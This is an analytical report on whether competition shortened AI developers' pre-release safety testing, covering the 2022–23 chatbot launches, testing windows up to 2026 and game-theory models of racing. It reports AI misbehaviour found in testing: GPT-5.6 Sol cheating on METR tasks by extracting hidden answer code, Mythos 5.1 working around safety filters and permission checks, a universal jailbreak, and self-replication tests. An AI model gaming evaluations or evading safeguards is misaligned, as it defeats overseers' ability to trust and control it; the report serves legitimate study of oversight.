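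In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviews new models before their first release. In an account of its policies, Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had been told that Microsoft began its test in India without the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely.

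Microsoft denied this at the time. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, its spokesman Frank Shaw said that the tests in India had not used OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

Later accounts support Kokotajlo. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, according to a summary by Windows Central. In 2026, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* stated as fact that GPT-4 had been used in India, and listed this among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. It is unclear whether the complaints from India reached the people who chose the February date.

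### Warnings inside the companies

About ten months before Google released Bard, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of society. The New York Times based its account of both companies on internal documents and what 15 current and former employees told it. Five of them said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own guidelines. Three people said that ethics staff who asked what data OpenAI had used got no answer. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people did have access to the data and that experts across the company had worked on Bing. Semafor noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written that the company thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it.

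OpenAI also advised Microsoft to go slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* and Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI staff reportedly warned that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange replies. Both articles rely on the same report, so neither independently confirms it, but the warning quite closely describes what then happened.

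At Google, two members of Gennai's team assessed Bard in March and recommended blocking its release, according to two people familiar with the process. These people said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed more risks. She also said reviewers were not supposed to advise whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment.

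Both sides therefore agree that she edited the document but disagree about whether she made it milder. If her defence is correct and the reviewers had no say over an "experiment", Google could avoid a possible veto by choosing that label. El Mhamdi, who resigned from Google that year, called the industry's behaviour "premature deployment".

### What each company cut and what it kept

In this table, "reportedly" marks a claim that rests wholly or mainly on unnamed sources.

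| Product | What the company kept | What it cut or skipped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A trial with about 50 people; two weeks of red teaming; a content filter; hosted access | Any stage between the small trial and the whole public; notice to the board; reportedly, the wait until GPT-4 was ready |
| Bing | A trial in India; an assessment before launch; a limited preview | Any visible response to the complaints from India; reportedly, the safety board's approval for that trial and the slower pace that OpenAI advised |
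| Bard | Six weeks with trusted testers; a waiting list; a risk review before wider access | Reportedly, the reviewers' recommendation to block the release |

Google hurried Bard's launch but still took 43 days to go from trusted testers to a waiting list, and Fortune (2023) reported that Google would not say how many people it would admit. Google said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of internal debates. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone from the first day, limited only by server capacity.

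### Did rivalry change the dates?

Google almost certainly moved its release dates earlier. It had kept a comparable system from the public for about two years, then announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Named witnesses, a recording and Google's own posts support this conclusion, so it does not depend on anonymous sources.

Microsoft began its project before ChatGPT was released, which weakens the case that competition hurried its launch. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October the company moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups, and in November users in India were complaining about the new chatbot. Microsoft already had a rival in Google, and Mollman (2023) called Bing a distant second in search. That rivalry may well explain why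 Microsoft ignored advice to slow down, but none of these reports mentions a later launch date that Microsoft abandoned.

In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes by a margin of weeks. The email can't have caused the February launch, which came before it, and Google's later recovery with Gemini counts against his theory. But a manager who believes that a few weeks decide the market will cut a few weeks of testing, even if the belief is false.

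### Would more time have caught the faults?

A fact-checker with a search engine could have caught the telescope error in Bard's publicity. A longer testing period would not have caught it unless someone had checked the publicity.

OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT invented facts. It listed this first among the known limitations and explained why it was difficult to fix. Two years later Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, still called it a problem. Another month of testing would not have fixed it. A slower launch might have helped other people prepare, though. Many schools rushed to ban ChatGPT because they feared cheating, and a term's notice would have given them time to change how they set assignments.

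Bing is the most useful case. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". His colleague Yusuf Mehdi argued in the same month that a company has to test a product with people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises that view. Scott and Mehdi had a point, since users found the fault and Microsoft's staff apparently did not. But users in India had found it in a trial more than two months before the launch, so Microsoft had time to act. It lacked a process that made the launch depend on the trial's results.

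A handful of posts on a support forum are easy to miss, and the version Microsoft released in February was not identical to the one in India. But Microsoft could have found the problem through ordinary testing. It set the five-turn limit on the assumption that long conversations triggered the problem, and a tester can hold a two-hour conversation in an afternoon.

### How serious was the harm?

Most of the harm journalists described in those months was minor. People received false answers, some students cheated, and a few users had upsetting conversations. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. Spam, scams and invented references in court filings followed as use grew, but these came from the technology's general weaknesses, and launching in March instead of November would mostly have postponed them. The slower damage Microsoft's ethicists feared, such as weaker critical thinking, would take years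 to appear and would be hard to trace to one release date.

The harm was modest largely because these models were so limited. One of ChatGPT's developers recalled that it couldn't do arithmetic. The companies may also have taken risks because they thought the stakes were low, which makes the episode weak evidence of how they would treat a model they believed to be dangerous. It is better evidence about their procedures. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the joint safety board to review frontier models before release, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model. If the later accounts are right, Microsoft let members of the public in India use it before the board had approved it.

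## How much have testing and staged access shrunk since 2023?

Outside testers worked with versions of GPT-4 for months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In early 2026, testers whose testing dates are public had about a week with a new frontier model, and sometimes only a few working days. Most of this decline had happened by September 2024, and developers still keep some of their strongest models in-house for months before releasing anything comparable. Both facts complicate the view, common among critics, that competition has caused a steady decline.

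### The hold on GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and worked with more than 50, in fields from cybersecurity to chemistry. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with partial safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain it.

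One of these partners, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources without help, and found that it could not. But ARC never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, days before release, though it had tested similar versions earlier. A long delay before release can therefore still leave little time to test the version that people will use.

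OpenAI said it waited to release GPT-4 partly because the launch might push other developers to lower their safety standards and hurry their own work, which it called "acceleration risk". It recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how changes to the timing, publicity and marketing of the launch would affect measurable signs of that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI did not publish how large a reduction they expected, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

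Nobody can check the forecast, because the September release did not happen. But the exercise shows that OpenAI had considered how its release date might affect its rivals' caution, and had received advice to wait longer.

Some members of the public were already using GPT-4 technology through Bing five weeks before OpenAI's own launch, so the hold was less complete than it looks. Using GPT-4 as the starting point also makes the decline in testing look larger. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months earlier, after two weeks of red teaming, and testing has not obviously shrunk since then, though it has shrunk enormously since GPT-4.

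### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was the first big test of OpenAI's preparedness framework, its policy for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal cited three people who said safety staff felt pressure to rush the checks to meet the launch date the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

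A member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a single week. He said this was long enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team would not want to repeat it. The team had rehearsed beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it let the testers object to the new model without cancelling the launch. But the team had to warn the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results.

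OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners and said the company would allow more time in future. GPT-4o is the best-supported case of shortened testing, since OpenAI and its critics agree that the tests took one week. The evidence linking this to Google is weaker, because the Post's sources blamed a date chosen by OpenAI's leaders and did not mention the conference.

The week also covers only one set of tests. Outside red teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June, according to the system card quoted in miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Red teamers had about ten weeks before the launch, and some were still working six weeks after it. OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, so the public used the model for 87 days without the full safety report.

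### Days for o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers feared OpenAI was rushing out its technology without adequate safeguards. The newspaper spoke to eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They said they had "just days" to evaluate new models. Some had less than a week to test o3, a model built to reason at length before answering.

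The sources compared this with the six months they were given to test GPT-4, when some worrying capabilities emerged only after two months. A test lasting a few days could easily miss an ability that hard to find, although testers now have better tools than in 2022. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the sources' view that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly also mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose downloadable models were gaining ground.

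OpenAI disputed this picture. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that the descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The evaluation group METR had more than a few days to test o3, with 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR's own report. So the complaint was probably true of only some testers.

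Testers also objected that they sometimes received less advanced versions of a model than the public later got. This is a weakness in the testing, but it isn't a sign of decline, because ARC had the same problem when it tested GPT-4.

In the same month, Obsolete noted, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. By 2026 the documents looked better. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June with a system card of more than 300 pages, dated the same day. A long report gives outsiders more to check, though it doesn't prove that the testing was careful.

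### What outside testers have had since

The table below draws mainly on miclchen's collection of quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen checked only some of it, so individual entries may be wrong. The collection also leaves out the many models for which nobody published how long evaluators had access. AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

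| Model | Released | Time for testing before release | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts: about six months | ARC did not have the final version |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests: one week; outside red teamers: about ten weeks | System card came 87 days later |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: 6 days | Tests ended three days before release |
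| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days | METR had an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week | |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR: 15 days to three weeks | Some others reportedly had less than a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks | Access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI: less than a week | Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
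| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI: 8 days | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI: 3 working days | Another tester declined to give a formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group: 8 days | AISI could not verify the final safeguards |

The comparison is fairest when the tester and developer stay the same. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks for a smaller update. Based on those figures alone, testing appeared to be recovering in the summer of 2025.

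By contrast, AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days with Claude Opus 4.5 to 3 working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long, so the model was released without one.

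*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, with METR among the outside testers. The decision may have had nothing to do with haste, but it left AISI, an experienced tester, no time to test the model before release.

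Most of these windows are much shorter than specialists recommend. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Of the windows since 2025 in the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 began that long before release.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model and soon reached its usage cap. A week with a high cap can allow more testing than a month with a low one, so the dates in the table only roughly show how much testing was possible.

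### Launches close to a rival's

After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, as Google had done over ChatGPT three years earlier. Goldman (2025) reported on his memo on 2 December. Within a week, The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after ‘code red’ declared* (2025) cited a report by The Verge that OpenAI would launch GPT-5.2 earlier than planned. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some staff had apparently wanted to postpone the release to allow more development.

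OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not why it came that week. Executives said selected business customers had been testing the model for "several weeks" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*), which would mean OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

That is good evidence that OpenAI did not rush to build the model, but weaker evidence about the time between finishing the model and releasing it, because a company can finish on schedule and then shorten that wait. The customers, who included the note-taking company Notion and the legal startup Harvey, were testing how well the model worked rather than looking for dangers. Without OpenAI's original launch date, we can't tell whether the code red reduced GPT-5.2's safety testing.

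Two months later, on 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). AISI had already finished its three working days with Opus 4.6, so OpenAI's announcement that day can't have shortened them. If rivalry did cut the testing, it did so in the weeks before, when each company may have expected the other to launch soon, but release times alone would not show that.

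Launches can also fall close together, as they would in a race, after a developer has delayed its release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the rollout began on 3 September, which was two days after the date on Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release in August over a possible critical risk. Counting launches close to a rival's would therefore be a poor measure of how much testing developers cut.

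### Can a shorter test be as good?

Developers can now do some testing much faster. Before GPT-5.6's general release in July 2026, OpenAI spent about 700,000 hours of chip time on automated red teaming, according to its *GPT‑5.6* (2026). On 10,000 chips, that would take 70 hours. No team of people could try as many attacks in three days, so a shorter period before release in 2026 might include more testing than a longer one in 2022.

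OpenAI called GPT-5.6's evaluation period its most extensive yet, and it gave trusted partners a limited preview before the general release. Testing and staged access have therefore not shrunk with every release. But OpenAI may not have chosen the delay freely, since AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* lists GPT-5.6 among the models whose release the US government restricted.

Automated tests are best at finding variations on faults that someone has already thought of. When AISI examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for almost any forbidden request, in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said red teaming by other outside groups had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not run its own tests on the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explained.

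AISI found the fault within a few hours but had no chance to check the repair. This suggests that a testing window should be long enough for testers to report a problem, engineers to fix it, and the same testers to try again. GPT-4's six months of testing allowed several such rounds, while a week may allow only one.

Another defence is that a small update needs less testing than a new generation, and that holding one for six months would make little sense. METR judged that, for the dangers it had studied, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, and two weeks may well have been enough to establish that.

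But small updates add up quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, matched or beat human experts on 38.8% of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. By December, GPT-5.2 did so on 70.9%, according to Kahn. If testers compare each model only with the one before, a large change can build up over several releases that each get only a short test.

Testing time can also become less useful as models become more capable. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks, in hours of work for a skilled person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, but over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, which is beyond the range its tasks can reliably measure. METR concluded that it had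 no robust measurement. More days with the same tasks would not have solved this, though more time might have let METR design better ones.

Cost also limits testing. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

However, outside testers now sometimes get much better access. METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluation team, received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version with restrictions removed, along with the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use. ARC did not get the final model in 2022, so an evaluator might reasonably prefer two weeks with METR's access to two months with ARC's.

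The people who describe these windows all have reasons to slant their accounts. Testers who speak anonymously to a newspaper are probably the most dissatisfied, so the eight sources on o3 may not be typical. But testers who speak openly depend on developers for access to the next model. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". Public reports may therefore understate how often testers found the time too short.

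### Months of use inside the company

Testing windows don't include the time when only staff use a model, which is still long for the newest models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model about as powerful as Mythos Preview, with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview 105 days earlier, so people outside the company and a small group of partners waited that long for comparable capability.

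For other models, the available dates at least set an upper limit on the time between the end of training and release. The training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, and their system card is dated 1 September. Training can't have ended before the date of the latest data, so Anthropic held them for three months at most. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months. On these figures, this period has roughly halved, which is a far smaller drop than the one reported for o3, from six months to a few days.

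Internal use exposed faults in Mythos 5.1, as it had in Mythos Preview. Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 outputs, a tester who examines 3,000 has about a 26% chance of seeing it. A company whose staff use the model all day will produce far more outputs than that, so the behaviour is more likely to appear.

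Outsiders cannot verify most of this, however, because the developer decides which incidents to disclose. Staff are likely to use a model for research and programming, so they may never encounter the faults that would affect a teenager or a fraud victim. A long period of private use may also carry risks.

Some testing may be moving earlier. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff cannot use a model until it passes an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outside testers should also start during training, because a model could do harm before it is released. If developers followed that advice, the testing period just before release could shrink even as total testing grew.

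### What would settle the trend

The most useful evidence would be a log for every major release, with the dates when the developer finished training, first let staff use the model, gave each outside group access, last changed the safeguards, and released the model to the public. It would also record which version each group received, how much the group was allowed to use it, and which planned tests the group did not finish. Developers already have nearly all of this information. Publishing it for every model would remove the bias in the current record, which includes only the cases that someone chose to disclose.

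Such a log would show whether buffers are shrinking, but not whether competition is the cause. To determine that, researchers would need each developer's original planned launch date and the reasons for every change to it. They could then check whether developers move launches earlier more often after a rival's surprise release than at other times, and whether they do so by cutting testing or something harmless, such as marketing.

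Finally, researchers could measure what testers would have found with more time by giving them another month with a model after its release and counting the serious faults that the original tests had missed. If testers found almost none, a one-week window would look adequate, but if they were still finding serious faults in the third and fourth weeks, the loss of testing time since GPT-4 would matter a great deal.

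## When does rivalry lead every developer to release sooner than it would like?

Records of past launches rarely show when a developer would have released its model if its rivals had waited. Economists study that question with games, in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model and can either test it for three more months or release it now. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to a developer, counting profit, reputation and avoided accidents.

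| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8 each | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A releases now | A gets 10, B gets 3 | 5 each |

If B waits, A gets 8 by waiting too and 10 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 3 by waiting and 5 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. This is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had waited.

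A has two reasons to release early. It would gain 2 points by releasing first if B waits, and it would lose 2 points by waiting if B releases. Even if A were certain that B would wait, it would still have the first reason, so trust alone doesn't solve the problem.

Now suppose a lone release is worth 7 instead of 10, perhaps because most early customers would leave once the rival's model arrived. If B waits, A gets 8 by waiting and 7 by releasing. Waiting together is now an equilibrium, meaning neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. But releasing together is still an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival releases gets 5 by releasing and only 3 by waiting.

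A's choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) and releasing is worth 7p + 5(1 − p). Waiting is better only if p is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to wait will therefore release early, even though it would gain nothing by getting ahead of a rival that waits.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions that only the order of the numbers in such a table deserves much weight. The order determines which outcomes are equilibria, but the two-thirds figure depends on the exact numbers, so it is only an illustration.

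### Conditions that favour waiting

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to a change in the game. "Low advantage" means that a company gains little by not cooperating, as when the 10 falls to 7. "Shared upside" means that cooperation brings large benefits, as when the 8 rises to 11. Either change would remove the temptation to stop cooperating.

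"Low exposure" means that a company loses little if it is the only one to cooperate, and "shared downside" means that everyone suffers if nobody does. Both reduce the fear of waiting alone. In the version with 7, raising the lone waiter's payoff from 3 to 4 lowers the confidence a company needs in order to wait from two-thirds to one-half. Lowering the payoff for releasing together from 5 to 4 has the same effect. "High trust" means having that confidence, and it helps only once the temptation has gone.

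Even a very large danger may not stop developers from releasing. In a version of the original game, any release, by one developer or both, carries a risk of disaster that lowers each developer's score by d points on average. If its rival waits, a developer gets 10 − d by releasing and 8 by waiting, so it waits if d is more than 2. If its rival releases, it gets 5 − d by releasing and 3 − d by waiting, so it releases however large d is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When a disaster would hit everyone, players may deploy early no matter how bad it would be.

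The danger still matters, because the greater it is, the less confident a developer needs to be that its rival will wait. A developer will wait if it thinks the chance of its rival waiting is above 2/d, or 10% when d = 20. The example also assumes that a second release adds no risk. If the second model might have a dangerous fault of its own, its developer has a reason to wait even after the first has been released.

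Developers also face each other again at the next launch. Suppose each one waits at every launch unless the other has released early before, in which case it always releases early from then on. A developer that releases early then gains 2 points once and loses 3 points at every later launch. Waiting is worthwhile if a developer values each launch at least 40% as much as the one before it. This condition fails for a company that may run out of money before the next launch, or one that expects the current race to be the last.

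### A model of release dates

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies release their technology, whereas most formal models of AI racing concern how fast they develop it. Two companies each have an AI model that may be unsafe, and each can release in the first or second period. A company that releases in the first period learns from the market whether its model is safe, and withdraws it if not. A company that waits can first run tests, which catch an unsafe model with some probability. If its rival has already released a safe model, the rival keeps more than half the market.

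The size of that share can decide the outcome. In an example with two equally weighted periods, a sole seller with a safe model earns a profit of 1 per period. Each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and an accident would cost a sole seller 10. One period of testing catches every fault. A company that releases early alone then loses 0.1 on average in the first period, with 0.9 in expected profit and 1.0 in expected accident costs, so two companies acting together would both wait.

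When the companies decide separately, each also considers the second period. There is an 81% chance that both models are safe. In that case, if only one company released first, it has, say, 70% of the market instead of 50%. That advantage is worth 0.162 on average, which exceeds the loss of 0.1.

| Share the first mover keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Lone early releaser | Lone waiter | Equilibrium |
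|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.557 | 0.333 | Both release early |
| 60% | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.476 | 0.414 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 55% | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.436 | 0.455 | Both wait |

With a 70% share, the payoffs have the same order as in the original game. With a 60% share, they have the same order as in the version with 7. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in cases like the 60% one to fear of missing out. Evidence on how quickly customers try new chatbots suggests that a lead of a few weeks usually brings only a small lasting advantage, which is closer to the bottom row. A developer that is first to solve a problem for large business customers may be closer to the top row.

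Similar technology makes early release more tempting. If both companies build on the same methods, it is more likely that both models are safe, and a first-mover advantage is worth most when the rival's model is also safe. In the example, the chance that both are safe would rise from 81% to 90% if the risks were perfectly shared.

Rivalry can also delay release. If tests are poor and the two companies' models have the same flaws, each company would like the other to release first and reveal them. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, competition makes companies release too early when the chance of an unsafe model is fairly low. When the chance is higher, too few companies release in the first period. When it is higher still, no company does, whether they compete or cooperate.

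"Too early" here means earlier than would maximise the two companies' joint profit. The public might want them to wait even longer, because the companies pay for only part of the harm an accident causes.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between more than two teams to build the first powerful AI, and many later papers build on it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster therefore hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes.

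Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is a risk of disaster that is higher by x, but the team bears this only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n among n teams. The gain and the price balance when

s = μ/(en),

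or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. In a larger field, each team is less likely to be the one whose caution matters, so it gives up more of it.

Disaster is more likely when every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team then cuts its safety precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Less enmity greatly reduces the risk. If enmity (e) is 0.5, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions, while two that know every capability face a 42% chance of disaster.

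Adding teams can reduce risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners. If skill also matters much more than corner-cutting, a weak team is less likely to win as the number of teams grows. With μ (the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting) at 6 and e (the enmity between teams) at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

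The finding about knowledge also doesn't always hold. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close may cut corners to win. Frontier developers release models within weeks of each other and publish comparable test scores, so they are probably in the second, more dangerous situation.

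Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of rivals with a different model. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed.

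Above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is the comparison of 5 − d with 3 − d again, and it could be why some executives warn about AI while investing heavily in it.

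Giving every company more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on the risk of a catastrophe depends on the same critical number of companies. Below that number, the risk falls because companies spend enough of the extra resources on safety, and above it the risk rises.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that one company can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to a slower and safer approach. The commitment reduces the pressure on rivals, which can leave all the companies better off. A rival that expects the company to speed up again has no reason to slow down.

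### Restraint without an agreement

In the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita, companies choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change their speed of development at any time. They wrote it in September, the month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing. They ask whether companies that care only about profit would pace themselves without government intervention.

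The model has a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, where 1 is a company's maximum speed of development. There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once that company passes it, both companies face a hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives), and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. If both advance together, each company's profit grows at the net rate α − β.

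Suppose the companies are level with each other and with the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year until disaster strikes. If both pace themselves to stay exactly on the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and costs λ in hazard, so pacing is worth more to both companies if

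λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

With a net profit growth rate of 0.2 and a safety speed of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year. Faster safety progress lowers the cutoff, to 0.05 a year at a safety speed of 0.75.

Pacing together is an equilibrium whenever the hazard is at or above that cutoff. Racing together is an equilibrium up to a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. The second cutoff is higher because a leader that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still loses business to its rival's progress. It depends on α rather than the net rate. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the second cutoff is 0.25 a year, so both outcomes are equilibria when the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.25.

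The table below uses these figures and a discount rate of 30% a year. It gives values in multiples of a year's profit at the starting rate. The last column shows how long companies can hide their progress from each other before pacing breaks down.

| Hazard a year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium if progress is public | Longest delay before rivals see progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
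| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | About 4 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | About 22 months |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Pacing | Any delay |

At a hazard of 0.05, both companies prefer to race, so rivalry isn't forcing them to. The public may well want them to slow down, because it would bear losses that the companies ignore. At 0.11 or 0.15, both would rather pace, but they can get stuck in a race if each expects the other to keep racing. This is closer to the version of the game with 7 than to the original dilemma. Slowing down first is less risky for companies that can see each other's progress and respond at once.

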